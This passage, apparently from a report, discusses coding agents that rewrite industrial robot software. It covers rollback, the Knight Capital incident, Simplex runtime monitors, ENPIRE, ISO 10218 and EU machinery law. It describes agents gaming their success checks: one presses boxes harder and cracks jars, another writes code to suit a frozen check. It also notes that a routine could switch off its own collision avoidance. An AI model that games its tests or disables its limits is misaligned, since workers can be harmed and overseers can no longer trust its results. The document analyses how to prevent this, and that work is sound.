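**Removing only the bad change** keeps the other 120. Version-control software can often do this automatically if no later change edited the same lines. It would report no conflict here, because press depth and lift speed are separate settings. But the arm would lift at 0.7 metres a second with the weaker grip and might drop boxes, so the engineer also has to remove the changes from days 2 and 5. The remaining 118 changes have never run together without the deeper press, so the result needs testing like any new version.

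The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the less likely it is that operators can remove the change that caused it without affecting later changes. If each later change has a 1 per cent chance of relying on the faulty one, independently of the others, the chance that none does is 0.99ⁿ after *n* changes. At 20 changes a day, that chance is 82 per cent after one day and 30 per cent after six.

The cell should stop first, because every pick may crack another jar. Stopping loses 720 boxes an hour, but it prevents further damage and doesn't require anyone to know which change was at fault. With so many later changes to check, the quickest safe way to restart is probably to load the old code, set today's cup length, and watch some picks closely before resuming normal work. The engineer can then put back the useful changes, such as the check for wet cartons, through the usual tests. If someone had found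 the fault within an hour or two, when there was only one later change to read, removing the bad change would have been simpler.

The change record helps to find dependent changes, but it can't show that the others are independent. All the evidence the agent collected from real picks after day 0 came from an arm that pressed too hard, so a change that seemed unrelated to press depth may have worked only because the grip was unusually firm.

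Frequent changes also make it harder to find a version worth restoring. At 20 changes a day, each version runs for an average of only 864 picks. Even if the robot dropped nothing while running the version before day 0, that version's true drop rate could be as high as about 0.35 per cent, or 60 boxes a day. A better choice is a version that an engineer has read and that has run unchanged for a week or more. The plant has to create such a version by pausing the agent's changes from time to time.

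### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a rollback made matters worse at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, in an incident that did not involve AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Knight had eight servers that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Its staff wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg.

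Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted these shares to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting the shares already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

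While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This rolled back only part of the system. Incoming orders still carried the flag with its new meaning, and the old code responded by activating Power Peg on those servers as well. Removing the newest code was a reasonable guess, and staff could do it without understanding that code, but they needed to know what would run in its place. Nobody at Knight had realised that the eighth server still had the old program, and Power Peg had not worked properly since 2005.

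Knight had a chance to notice the fault before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses. It also found that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The equivalent in the palletising cell is a written rule that lets a technician stop the arm before anyone has found the cause.

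### What stays changed

Luo and colleagues compare agents that rewrite ordinary software with robots that improve themselves. People can often restore a purely digital system from a saved copy and restart it in a fresh process. They can restore a robot's software too, but physical damage may remain, and a person or a special routine may have to put objects back in place. Each trial also takes robot time and wears the machine, while calibration drifts and objects move.

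In *RoboEvo²*, the software returns a simulation to the moment of failure by replaying the robot's recorded actions. When a real two-armed robot failed a task, an operator had to put the robot and the objects back by hand, and could do so only approximately.

By day 6 the palletising arm has pressed too hard on about 104,000 boxes. Rollback doesn't repair the cracked jars, many of which are already with customers. The suction cup may also have worn faster than usual, so the old code may behave differently from before. For example, a worn cup might take longer to grip firmly, and the old routine might raise an alarm more often.

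The six days of records also remain. If the test software counted every pick without a drop as a success, the agent could retrain the network that chooses grip points on data from an arm that was breaking jars. Luo and colleagues suggest recording which version of the evaluator labelled which data, so that people can trace such errors. If the plant kept a list of training data like the one Liu and colleagues save, it could find the six days of picks and leave them out.

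The agent may also write the same change again. If the plant restores the agent's memory from before day 0, the agent has no record of the cracked jars. It will see the same slow grips, and the same test will reward it for pressing harder. If the plant keeps the memory from day 6, the agent may still have a note that pressing harder works. The engineer should restore the old memory and add an entry recording that the plant tried the deeper press and why it was rejected. Luo and colleagues likewise advise keeping records of failed repairs, because a history of successes alone doesn't show when to avoid a repair.

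A note may not be enough, because the agent could find another way to press harder. Correcting the test so that it measures the force on the box is more reliable. The agent should make no further changes until an engineer has done this.

### Releasing to one machine first

Rollback cannot repair a crushed object, so Luo and colleagues want limits on physical trials in place before a robot adopts an update. They describe starting with isolated software tests, then moving to guarded trials on real equipment. At each stage, people record which assumptions they have tested and which physical risks remain.

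A plant with ten identical palletising cells could install each new version on one of them first. If the version cracks jars, only a tenth of the boxes are at risk. The other nine cells also provide a comparison, so if all ten start dropping boxes on the same day, the cause is more likely to be a fault in the cardboard than the new code.

The trial has to last long enough to reveal the fault. Suppose an arm normally drops one box in 5,000, or three or four a day, and a new version of its code doubles that to about seven. With the old version, the arm would still drop seven or more boxes on about one day in 16, so a single bad day is weak evidence of a fault. Over a week, the new version would drop about 48 boxes instead of about 24, which would be hard to miss. The cracked jars took six days to discover, so a three-day trial would have ended before the customer complained.

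The trial must also include the kind of work the new code was written for. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so the code handled no real orders of that kind during the early stages. In the palletising cell, a week of handling dry cartons would not test a change meant for wet ones.

A routine that works in one cell may fail in another, since it may depend on the worn suction cups on the first cell's arm. The plant could install the new version in one cell, then in three, then in all ten, and keep the old version ready on each. A plant with only one cell can run a new version for one shift while a technician watches, and return to the old one overnight.

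Keeping the old version until a new one beats it can also improve performance. Luo and colleagues describe a study in simulation in which one agent repeatedly revised the harness of another, a robot agent. The robot got worse within a few rounds when the researchers accepted every revision, but its success rate rose from 51 to 67 per cent when they accepted only revisions that beat the current version.

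Week-long trials are hard to combine with 20 changes a day. The plant can test one change a week and discard or postpone the other 139, or it can test a week's changes together. If a batch of 140 fails, the plant can easily return to the previous version, but someone still has to find out which change or combination of changes caused the failure.

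## Fixed limits around changing code

Reading, testing and restoring code take time, but a person who steps into the arm's path may have less than a second before it hits them. A plant can therefore keep one small part of the system simple, well understood and protected from changes by the agent, and use that part to limit what the rest of the system can do.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out a design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. He later explained the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they have not. The system runs the fast program, prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item, and checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program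 sorts the list instead. The answer is therefore always correct, even if nobody understands the fast program.

A list can be sorted again, but a collision can't be taken back, so a robot's monitor has to judge each command before the arm carries it out. In the palletising cell, it would work like this:

1. The picking routine, which the agent may rewrite, proposes the next movement.
2. The monitor works out every position and speed the arm could have by the next check.
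3. If a simple trusted controller could still stop the arm safely from all of them, the monitor lets the command through, even if it is a poor command.
4. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over at once. It brakes the arm along its path and keeps the vacuum on, so that the arm doesn't drop its box.

The plant also has to decide when the picking routine gets control back. The monitor could return control automatically, but faulty code would probably cause the same stop again, so it may be better to wait for a technician.

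Simplex was designed with software changes in mind, so it suits machines whose code keeps changing. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes it as a way to modify a control system safely while it runs. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's article, describes a laboratory where people could submit their own programs over the web to balance an upright pendulum. The laboratory switched to each new program without stopping the pendulum. If the program balanced it badly, even because of a deliberate bug, the trusted controller took over before the pendulum fell.

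Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has complex main flight-control software and a backup that uses simpler control laws from the older 747. The main software should keep the aircraft within the conditions the backup can handle.

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its trusted controller has to keep flying it safely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a ground-collision avoidance system whose trusted controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The palletising arm is an easier case because standing still is nearly always safe.

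### The recoverable region

A state is recoverable if the trusted controller could take over in that state and keep the machine safe from then on. Some safe states are not recoverable. An arm one centimetre from the fence and moving towards it at full speed hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

Suppose the arm moves in a straight line towards the fence. Its distance from the fence is *d*, its speed is *v*, and its brakes slow it at a steady rate *b*. It needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so the recoverable region is

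R = { (*d*, *v*) : *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) }

If an arm moving at 1 metre per second brakes to a stop in 0.4 seconds, its deceleration *b* is 2.5 metres per second squared and it travels 20 centimetres before stopping.

The monitor can't wait until the arm is exactly 20 centimetres away, because it checks only at intervals and the picking routine may speed the arm up between checks. If the interval is Δ*t* and the routine can accelerate the arm at up to *a*, the monitor should let a command through only if

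*d* ≥ *v*Δ*t* + ½*a*(Δ*t*)² + (*v* + *a*Δ*t*)²/(2*b*)

The first two terms are the distance the arm could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. With an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the monitor has to intervene at 23 centimetres if it checks every hundredth of a second, and at 58 centimetres if it checks every tenth of a second, so a slower monitor leaves the plant less working space.

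Yang, Islam and colleagues prove in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that this kind of rule keeps a machine safe. The arm starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor lets a command through only if the arm will stay safe until the next check and still be recoverable then. If the monitor can't verify this, the trusted controller takes over immediately, while the arm is still recoverable. The proof makes no assumption about how the picking routine works, so it holds however many times the robot rewrites that routine.

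For more complicated machines, engineers look for a function *B* that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or less wherever the machine may start, and never rises while the trusted controller runs the machine. The machine can then never reach an unsafe state. For the arm, *B* = *v*²/(2*b*) − *d* works. As the arm brakes, the distance it needs to stop and the distance it has left shrink by the same amount, so *B* stays constant. Yang and colleagues found such functions for a water tank and for a car approaching a stop sign. Software computed each function in under two seconds, and a separate program checked it. The search is much harder for an arm with six joints, which has at least twelve changing quantities, than for the car, which has only position and speed.

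### The stopping distance for a person

Unlike a fence, a person may be moving towards the arm. Suppose someone walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The sensors and safety controller take 0.1 seconds to detect the person, and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.4 seconds.

- The person walks for the whole half-second and covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres.
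- The arm covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres before it starts to brake. Its average speed while braking is half a metre a second, so it covers another 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 metres.

The gap between the arm and the person closes by 1.1 metres, so the monitor must act while the person is still at least that far away. The plant then adds a margin for measurement errors and for an outstretched hand. The calculation assumes the arm keeps moving straight at the person until it brakes, so the figure is the same whether the rewritten routine was about to turn the arm away or speed up the next pick.

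The result depends on the arm's speed, which the agent can change. If the agent raises it to 1.5 metres a second and the brakes are no stronger, braking takes 0.6 seconds and the gap closes by 1.72 metres. A monitor that still acts at 1.1 metres would be too late, even though nobody has edited the safety program. The safety controller therefore has to cap the arm's speed or recalculate that distance from the speed it measures. It should measure the speed with its own sensors, because the picking routine could supply a wrong figure.

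A new routine can also swing the arm closer to the opening. The light curtain stays where the integrator put it, so a person who breaks the beam then has less distance to cover before reaching the arm. The plant therefore needs a fixed boundary for the arm's movement as well as a speed limit.

A small edit to the safety program would be even worse. Adding the half-second forklift delay from the earlier example would increase the distance from 1.1 to 2.4 metres.

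### ISO 10218

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, is the first major revision since 2011. OEM Magazine reports that it makes requirements for functional safety explicit where the old edition only implied them. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly, such as a light curtain stopping the arm. The new edition also includes guidance on robots that work close to people, which used to be a separate document.

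According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the standard also now divides robots into two classes with different functional-safety requirements and adds requirements for cybersecurity. Explicit safety requirements make it easier for a plant with a coding agent to list the functions that the agent must not be able to edit. Cybersecurity matters because a limit stored in software is fixed only if no person or program can change it without permission.

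Buying a robot that meets the standard doesn't make the palletising cell safe. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard treats the robot as an "incomplete machine". It doesn't cover the gripper, the boxes, the fence or the distance to the light curtain, so whoever builds the cell has to assess them together. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that every robot maker still has gaps to close before meeting the new edition, and that the 2011 edition will probably remain valid until spring 2027.

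### Robots that check every movement

A fixed stopping distance can waste a lot of time, because the arm stops even for a person who is walking past. A robot that checks each movement separately can work closer to people. Althoff, Giusti and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with robot arms that people could take apart and rebuild (*Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification*).

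Each module of the arm stored a description of its own shape, weight and joints. After assembly, a central computer collected these descriptions, built a model of the whole arm and generated the code to control its motion. People still had to supply the arm's path. Nobody could have tested every possible arm in advance, so the researchers gave the robot a fixed method for checking its own movements.

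Before each short step, the robot plans the step and an emergency stop to follow it. It then calculates everywhere a nearby person could reach before the arm comes to rest. If neither the step nor the stop enters that space, the robot carries out the step. If the check fails or doesn't finish in time, it carries out the stop it verified one step earlier. The same happens if the planning computer crashes, because the robot stops by default unless it has verified another action. A person may still touch the arm, but only when it is still.

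Thirty people then fetched jigsaw pieces from the arm's working area while it moved. For some, the arm checked each step, and for the others, it stopped whenever anyone entered a fixed zone. The arm spent 36 per cent less time idle when it checked each step, and participants took about the same time to do the puzzle either way.

Althoff and colleagues suggest that a certification body could approve the checking software once instead of approving every new robot. The same reasoning applies to a cell whose agent makes thousands of changes a year. But the guarantee covers only collisions with the arm, and it depends on knowing where people are. The researchers tracked participants with infrared markers, which a forklift driver is unlikely to wear. They also assumed that nobody moves faster than 2 metres a second, a figure from another ISO standard. Using that speed in the palletising example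 would increase the stopping distance from 1.1 to 1.3 metres.

A more recent experiment shows how much can go wrong when a safety proof is applied to an actual machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex monitor for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They then reversed the untrusted controller's steering to test whether the monitor could keep the robot within that limit.

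In simulations based on the same equations as the safety calculation, looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. Those simplified equations didn't fully describe the real robot, which strayed outside the limit by as much as 11.4 metres under the same rule.

Looking further ahead solved the problem. With half a second of lookahead, the robot broke the limit only three times, by at most 11 centimetres, and only when the monitor could choose between two trusted controllers. With 0.75 seconds, it never strayed more than 70 centimetres. The monitor also kept the robot within its limit when the untrusted controller had learned to drive by imitating examples.

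Every run used the same mathematics, but the safe look-ahead had to come from measurements. A plant should likewise measure how far its own arm travels while braking with the heaviest box the arm handles, and measure again whenever technicians replace the brakes or the gripper.

### ENPIRE

In June 2026, researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley let coding agents rewrite software for real robots while the limits around them stayed fixed. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used up to eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, several cameras, a computer and its own coding agent.

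In the first stage, with people guiding them, the agents wrote three things for each task: safety limits on the arms' positions and movements, a program that returned the objects to their starting places, and a check for whether an attempt had succeeded. For the check, people recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast it had to be. The check for threading a zip tie, for example, used two camera views because a miss could look like a success from a single view. People assessed the results, and the agents revised them. The researchers then froze all three, so the agents could use them but no longer change them.

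In the second stage, the agents worked without human help. Each could rewrite the code that trained its robot's neural networks or write control programs directly. It tried a change on the robot, studied the videos and measurements, and tried again. If an arm broke a safety limit, the attempt counted as a failure and the station reset itself. The agents ran in a restricted workspace, but they had unlimited internet access and didn't need approval for individual actions.

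The agents shared their work through Git, a version-control system that programmers use to record and combine changes. Each kept its own branch of the code and could copy whatever had worked at another station.

The robots learned four tasks:

- pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position without gripping it
- inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes
- seating a graphics card in its slot on a computer's motherboard
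- cutting the tail off a zip tie with scissors.

Xiao and colleagues report a 99 per cent success rate on tasks including the block, the pins and the zip tie, counting a task as a success if the robot completed it within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44 per cent of them would reach 99 per cent in eight. The robots could see what had gone wrong and adjust, so the rate for a single try may be quite different, and it can't be worked out from the 99 per cent figure. Being able to recover is useful in a factory too, but a palletising arm that needed several tries per box would hold up the line.

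With more robots, the agents finished sooner but used more total robot time. With one station, they needed about five hours to master the block and more than an hour and a half to master the pins. With eight stations, they needed about two hours for the block and about 40 minutes for the pins. Total robot time therefore rose from five hours to 16 for the block, and from about one and a half hours to more than five for the pins.

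Three agents solved the block task in a simulator, but two of them failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied between attempts.

Code is harder for people to follow when agents share it between stations. An engineer responsible for one station could find that its newest code came from an agent at another station an hour earlier. In one run on the pin task, the agents recorded at least 76 ideas. One raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points, and two later ones added about a point each. Git keeps a searchable history, but faults can spread between stations as easily as improvements.

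### How fixed ENPIRE's limits were

Hu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues froze the whole program, which gave people something stable to study. ENPIRE froze only the rules around the program. People could study those fixed rules too, but they gave up understanding each new version so that the program could keep learning.

But freezing these limits also preserves any mistakes in them, and agents had helped to write them. An agent that misjudges how far an arm can swing may set the boundary too wide and later write code that relies on it. Human assessment reduces this risk much more if people try to break the limits than if they only watch the robot succeed. In a factory, an engineer should write the limits that protect people, or at least derive them independently.

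Some of ENPIRE's protection came from hardware control settings that limited how hard its grippers closed, so a gripper would stall on a misaligned pin instead of breaking something. This would work even if the cameras and the success check were wrong. But the agents could send force commands to the gripper, so a plant copying the design should set the maximum force in the motor controller, where the agents can't raise it.

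Access to such settings matters because a program may have good reason to suspend a limit. In ENPIRE's separate simulation tests, the agents' programs could call a function that switched off collision avoidance. Xiao and colleagues intended it for brief, deliberate contact, since a robot can't push a door without touching it. In a real cell, a routine with access to the same function could switch off its own protection, so the safety controller would have to enforce a limit that the routine can't suspend.

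The success check differs from the other limits because it steers everything the agents learn. Luo and colleagues warn that an automatic check can miss what its sensors don't measure, and that the robot may then learn and repeat the error. In the palletising cell, a check based on vacuum would count a box as delivered even if its bottom had opened and its contents had fallen out. Freezing that check would stop the agent from making it easier to pass, but the agent would still write code to suit it, as the kitchen robot's agent did with its parking distance. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends concealed tests. Staff could run one by opening a random sample of boxes each day and keeping the results from the agent.

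### Harms outside the limits

Fixed limits reliably prevent only the hazards that engineers considered when setting them. The light curtain stops the arm when a person comes in, but it doesn't stop a box from flying out. If the gripper lets go of a box at a height of 2 metres while moving sideways at 1 metre a second, the box lands about 60 centimetres away. At 4 metres a second, it lands more than 2.5 metres away, possibly on the other side of the fence. A speed limit chosen to protect people inside the cell would also prevent this, but only by luck unless an engineer has worked out how far a box could be thrown.

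Most limits also have nothing to do with product quality. The arm that cracked jars by pressing too hard could have done so at a safe speed, inside its boundary and with nobody nearby. The plant could add a limit on force, but a force that is safe for tins may break glass, so somebody has to update quality limits when the product changes.

Two machines can each obey their own limits and still collide. Suppose a second arm works on the same pallet, and the two arms move towards each other at 1 metre a second each. Each needs 30 centimetres to detect the other and stop. If each monitor treats the other arm as stationary, both act when the gap is 30 centimetres, but the two arms together need 60. If the engineers make both monitors more cautious, each arm may stop and wait for the other, which is safe but halts work until a technician intervenes. Someone therefore has to set limits for the pair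 and check them again whenever the plant adds a machine.

The monitor also needs working hardware. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* warns that the machine loses its protection if an operating-system fault crashes the monitor or the trusted controller. This is a reason for caution in plants where the safety program and the ordinary program share a PLC. Canadian nuclear regulation requires safety systems to be completely separate from control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. In the palletising cell, engineers can at least wire the brakes to engage whenever the monitor's signal disappears.

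An agent scored on speed will tend to write code that runs close to the limits. The arm may spend much of the day just inside its boundary, where a small sensor error matters most, and the monitor may stop it often. Frequent stops reduce output, and managers may feel pressure to relax the limit when they should change the routine instead. Counting stops as failures in the agent's tests, as ENPIRE did, gives the agent a reason to write code that stays further from the limits.

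People also have to fix what caused each stop. A technician who finds the arm halted near the fence knows that the limit worked, but still has to find out why the routine sent the arm there, and the code may have changed several times since the shift began. The monitor can help by recording which limit it enforced and the arm's position and speed at that moment.

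## What the law requires of machines that change themselves

From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells a new machine in the European Union, or builds one there for their own use, will have to limit what it can change about itself. The rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. There will be no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG.

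Most of the duties fall on manufacturers. Before selling a machine or first using it, the manufacturer must assess its risks, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, which shows that the machine meets the safety requirements in the regulation's Annex III. For most machines, nobody outside the company has to check this.

If an integrator delivers the palletising cell with the agent already connected, the integrator is the manufacturer. Its risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour or logic. The integrator therefore has to assess the code the agent might write later as well as the first version of `PickBox`. This is hardly possible unless something restricts the agent.

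### Changes a machine may not make

The main restriction is in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems. Manufacturers must prevent the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, including while the machine is learning. The restriction applies to control systems in general, so it covers the picking routine as well as the safety program.

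Version 418 of `PickBox`, which lifts a box after 0.4 seconds even if the grip is weak, would be a good test of this rule. The same section requires particular attention to preventing a machine from dropping or throwing what it holds, so an inspector could reasonably argue that the control system should have blocked version 418. The integrator might reply that the change could not lead to a hazardous situation because the fence and light curtain keep people away from anything the arm drops, but that defence would fail if the arm could throw a box over the fence.

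A manufacturer could comply by checking every edit for hazards before it runs, or by setting fixed limits that prevent any edit from creating a hazard. The regulation doesn't prescribe either method. At 20 edits a day, fixed limits look much more practical, because the manufacturer has to justify them only once.

The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change those limits in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. This would rule out the half-second delay to the light curtain, whether the agent or a technician added it. Annex III defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so the cracked jars don't count merely as spoiled goods, although the broken glass could injure whoever unpacks the box.

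Two further rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. One is that the control system must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space". A boundary that the agent can't edit would keep the arm within its space. The task is harder to enforce. If the integrator defined it as stacking sealed cartons and the agent writes a routine for open crates, the machine is acting outside its defined task even if the arm never crosses the boundary.

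Second, people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Rollback could help meet this requirement, provided it also works when the arm is halfway through a pick. The rule does not require the person making the correction to understand the code.

### Explanations for operators and records for authorities

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, deals most directly with operators' understanding. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour or logic must communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". Annex III defines operators as the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. The definition includes the controls engineer and the technician but not an accident investigator.

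In the palletising cell, a screen might show "Stopped: no firm grip after 5 seconds, check suction cup", which would help a technician explain the stop. But the requirement covers planned actions and doesn't mention edits to the program. Under version 418, the screen could correctly show "Lifting box" without anyone learning that the arm no longer waits for a firm grip. A stricter reading of "why" might require "Lifting after 0.4 seconds, grip still weak", which would reveal the fault.

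Section 1.1.9 requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and to provide this information at any time in an easily accessible form. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any modification to the software or its configuration. Read literally, this includes an agent's edit to `PickBox`.

On 5 November 2026, the European Commission's expert group approved a chapter of official guidance on this section, according to the *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine-safety software. The official guidance isn't legally binding.

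Other clauses set minimum periods for keeping records:

| Source of the duty | What it covers | How long | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1.1.9 | Interventions in software and changes to it | No period given | None given |
| Section 1.2.1, all control systems | Data on interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale or first use | Five years after the upload | Showing an authority that the machine conforms |
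| Section 1.2.1, self-evolving machines | Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | One year after collection | Showing an authority that the machine conforms |
| Article 10 | Technical documentation, with source code where relevant | At least ten years after sale or first use | Checks by authorities |

The five-year and one-year records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so they are more useful for audits than for the people who work with the machine. Neither clause gives an engineer, a technician or a workers' safety representative a right to see the records. A plant can keep a fuller change record for its own staff, but these clauses don't require one.

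The different retention periods could also leave an investigator without some of the data needed to explain an accident. Suppose the plant loads new safety software on 1 March 2027 and the arm injures someone the same day. In September 2028, the log must still show which version was running, but the plant may already have deleted the data on why that software failed to stop the arm. The list of versions covers only safety software, so it probably doesn't have to include `PickBox` 418, even if the weak grip caused the accident.

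Authorities can ask for source code if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as the currently installed version of the software, written in a programming language so that people can understand it. If a robot changes its code 20 times a day, the installed version is unlikely to be the one that ran during the accident. It may also be as hard to follow as the kitchen robot's code.

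### "Self-evolving behaviour"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", although several duties depend on the term. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, describes two readings. The narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning after they enter use. The broad reading covers any system that learned its behaviour from data, even if its weights never change again. Intertek favours the broad reading because a trained network can be unpredictable even after it stops learning. The company also sells assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit if more systems required them.

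The regulation's wording fits the narrow reading better, though the reasons behind it fit the broad one. Its introductory notes justify special treatment by citing dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen neural network has at least the first two. But the notes also exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a frozen network fairly well. Annex III likewise refers to a learning phase and to hazards that arise as behaviour evolves over a machine's life.

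Lawyers and officials haven't settled when machine learning in safety functions needs outside certification. Gowling WLG reads the law broadly, telling manufacturers in a briefing that any use of machine learning for safety functions will need it. IBF Solutions reports that in October 2026 the group drafting the official guidance had still not fully agreed on its text about AI-based safety functions.

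If a component has self-evolving behaviour, uses machine learning and performs a safety function, it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such work. A machine with such a system built in also needs this assessment, but only for that system. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that manufacturers in this category can't certify these products themselves.

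Suppose a plant replaces the palletising cell's light curtain with a camera whose neural network recognises people and stops the arm. If the plant keeps retraining the network, a notified body must assess it on either reading. If the weights are frozen, this rule requires an assessment only on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, the camera still counts as a device for detecting people, so its maker can avoid an outside assessment only by fully applying harmonised standards, the European standards that the Commission has accepted as a way to show compliance. Suitable standards may not exist yet for a new kind of camera.

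The picking agent needs no outside assessment under either reading, because picking boxes isn't a safety function. It could rewrite `PickBox` 7,300 times a year without a notified body examining the cell's code. But the rules on movement space, correction and communication use the wider phrase "behaviour or logic" and don't mention machine learning. An agent that rewrites the picking routine changes the machine's logic, so the cell probably falls under those rules even if the agent's language model never changes.

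### When a change makes someone the manufacturer

Older machines raise a different question. If a plant bought its palletising cell in 2024 and connects an agent in 2027, the cell was built under the old directive. The plant takes on a manufacturer's duties under the new regulation only if somebody makes a "substantial modification". The European Union's definition has four conditions, and a change must meet all of them:

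- It alters the machine physically or digitally after sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes the machine need either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

If the agent raises the arm's speed, the safety controller must react while a person is further away. The change is probably substantial if the plant has to add a laser scanner and reprogram the safety controller to use it, but probably not if lowering the speed again is enough, because the cell then needs no new protective device.

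Version 418 would probably not qualify as a substantial modification either, since restoring one line removes the risk. An edit can therefore make a machine more dangerous without qualifying. A cell from 2024 did not have to meet the new section 1.2.1, so such an edit there might fall under neither rule, although the plant would still have its ordinary duties as an employer.

Under the regulation, a "natural or legal person" (a human being or an organisation) who makes a substantial modification must carry out a new conformity assessment and declare, on their "sole responsibility", that the machine complies. A coding agent is neither, and the regulation doesn't specify who has carried out a change that software wrote and installed without approval.

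The plant that connected the agent and let it install its own changes seems most likely to be responsible. Responsibility is less clear if the integrator supplied the agent with the cell, because the integrator foresaw that the agent would edit `PickBox` but may not have foreseen this particular edit. If the integrator's risk assessment covers the edit, the change isn't a substantial modification and the integrator remains responsible for having allowed it. If not, the plant could become the machine's manufacturer, even though nobody there decided to change the machine. Both companies would benefit from specifying in writing exactly which edits the agent may make and having the harness reject all others.

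The new assessment has to come before the modified machine goes into service, but when an agent installs its own changes, they take effect before anyone has assessed them. With the 30-day reading backlog from the earlier example, the arm could make more than 500,000 picks before the engineer discovered that the plant should have reassessed the cell.

### The 2026 amendment

AI in machinery was also due to come under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some that serve as safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempted machinery from the direct application of most of those requirements.

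In their place, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and reflect its rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance.

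The industry argues that one machine should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws. *Wichtig*, a July 2026 article in the German online trade press, reports that industry associations and the Commission wanted to spare manufacturers two complete conformity procedures for the same product. According to the Machinery Regulation, about 98 per cent of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, so duplicated paperwork could be a real burden.

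Manufacturers also worry about having rules before they have the standards that explain how to meet them. At the Commission's meeting in April 2026, officials said that many of the position papers they had received included requests to delay the cybersecurity provisions in sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. The Commission did not foresee a delay. A European standard for those provisions was due for publication in October, three months before the provisions start to apply.

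Critics argue that the amendment leaves workers with too little protection until the delegated act applies. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article argues that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee, and that manufacturers have no equivalent set of AI-specific duties until the act applies.

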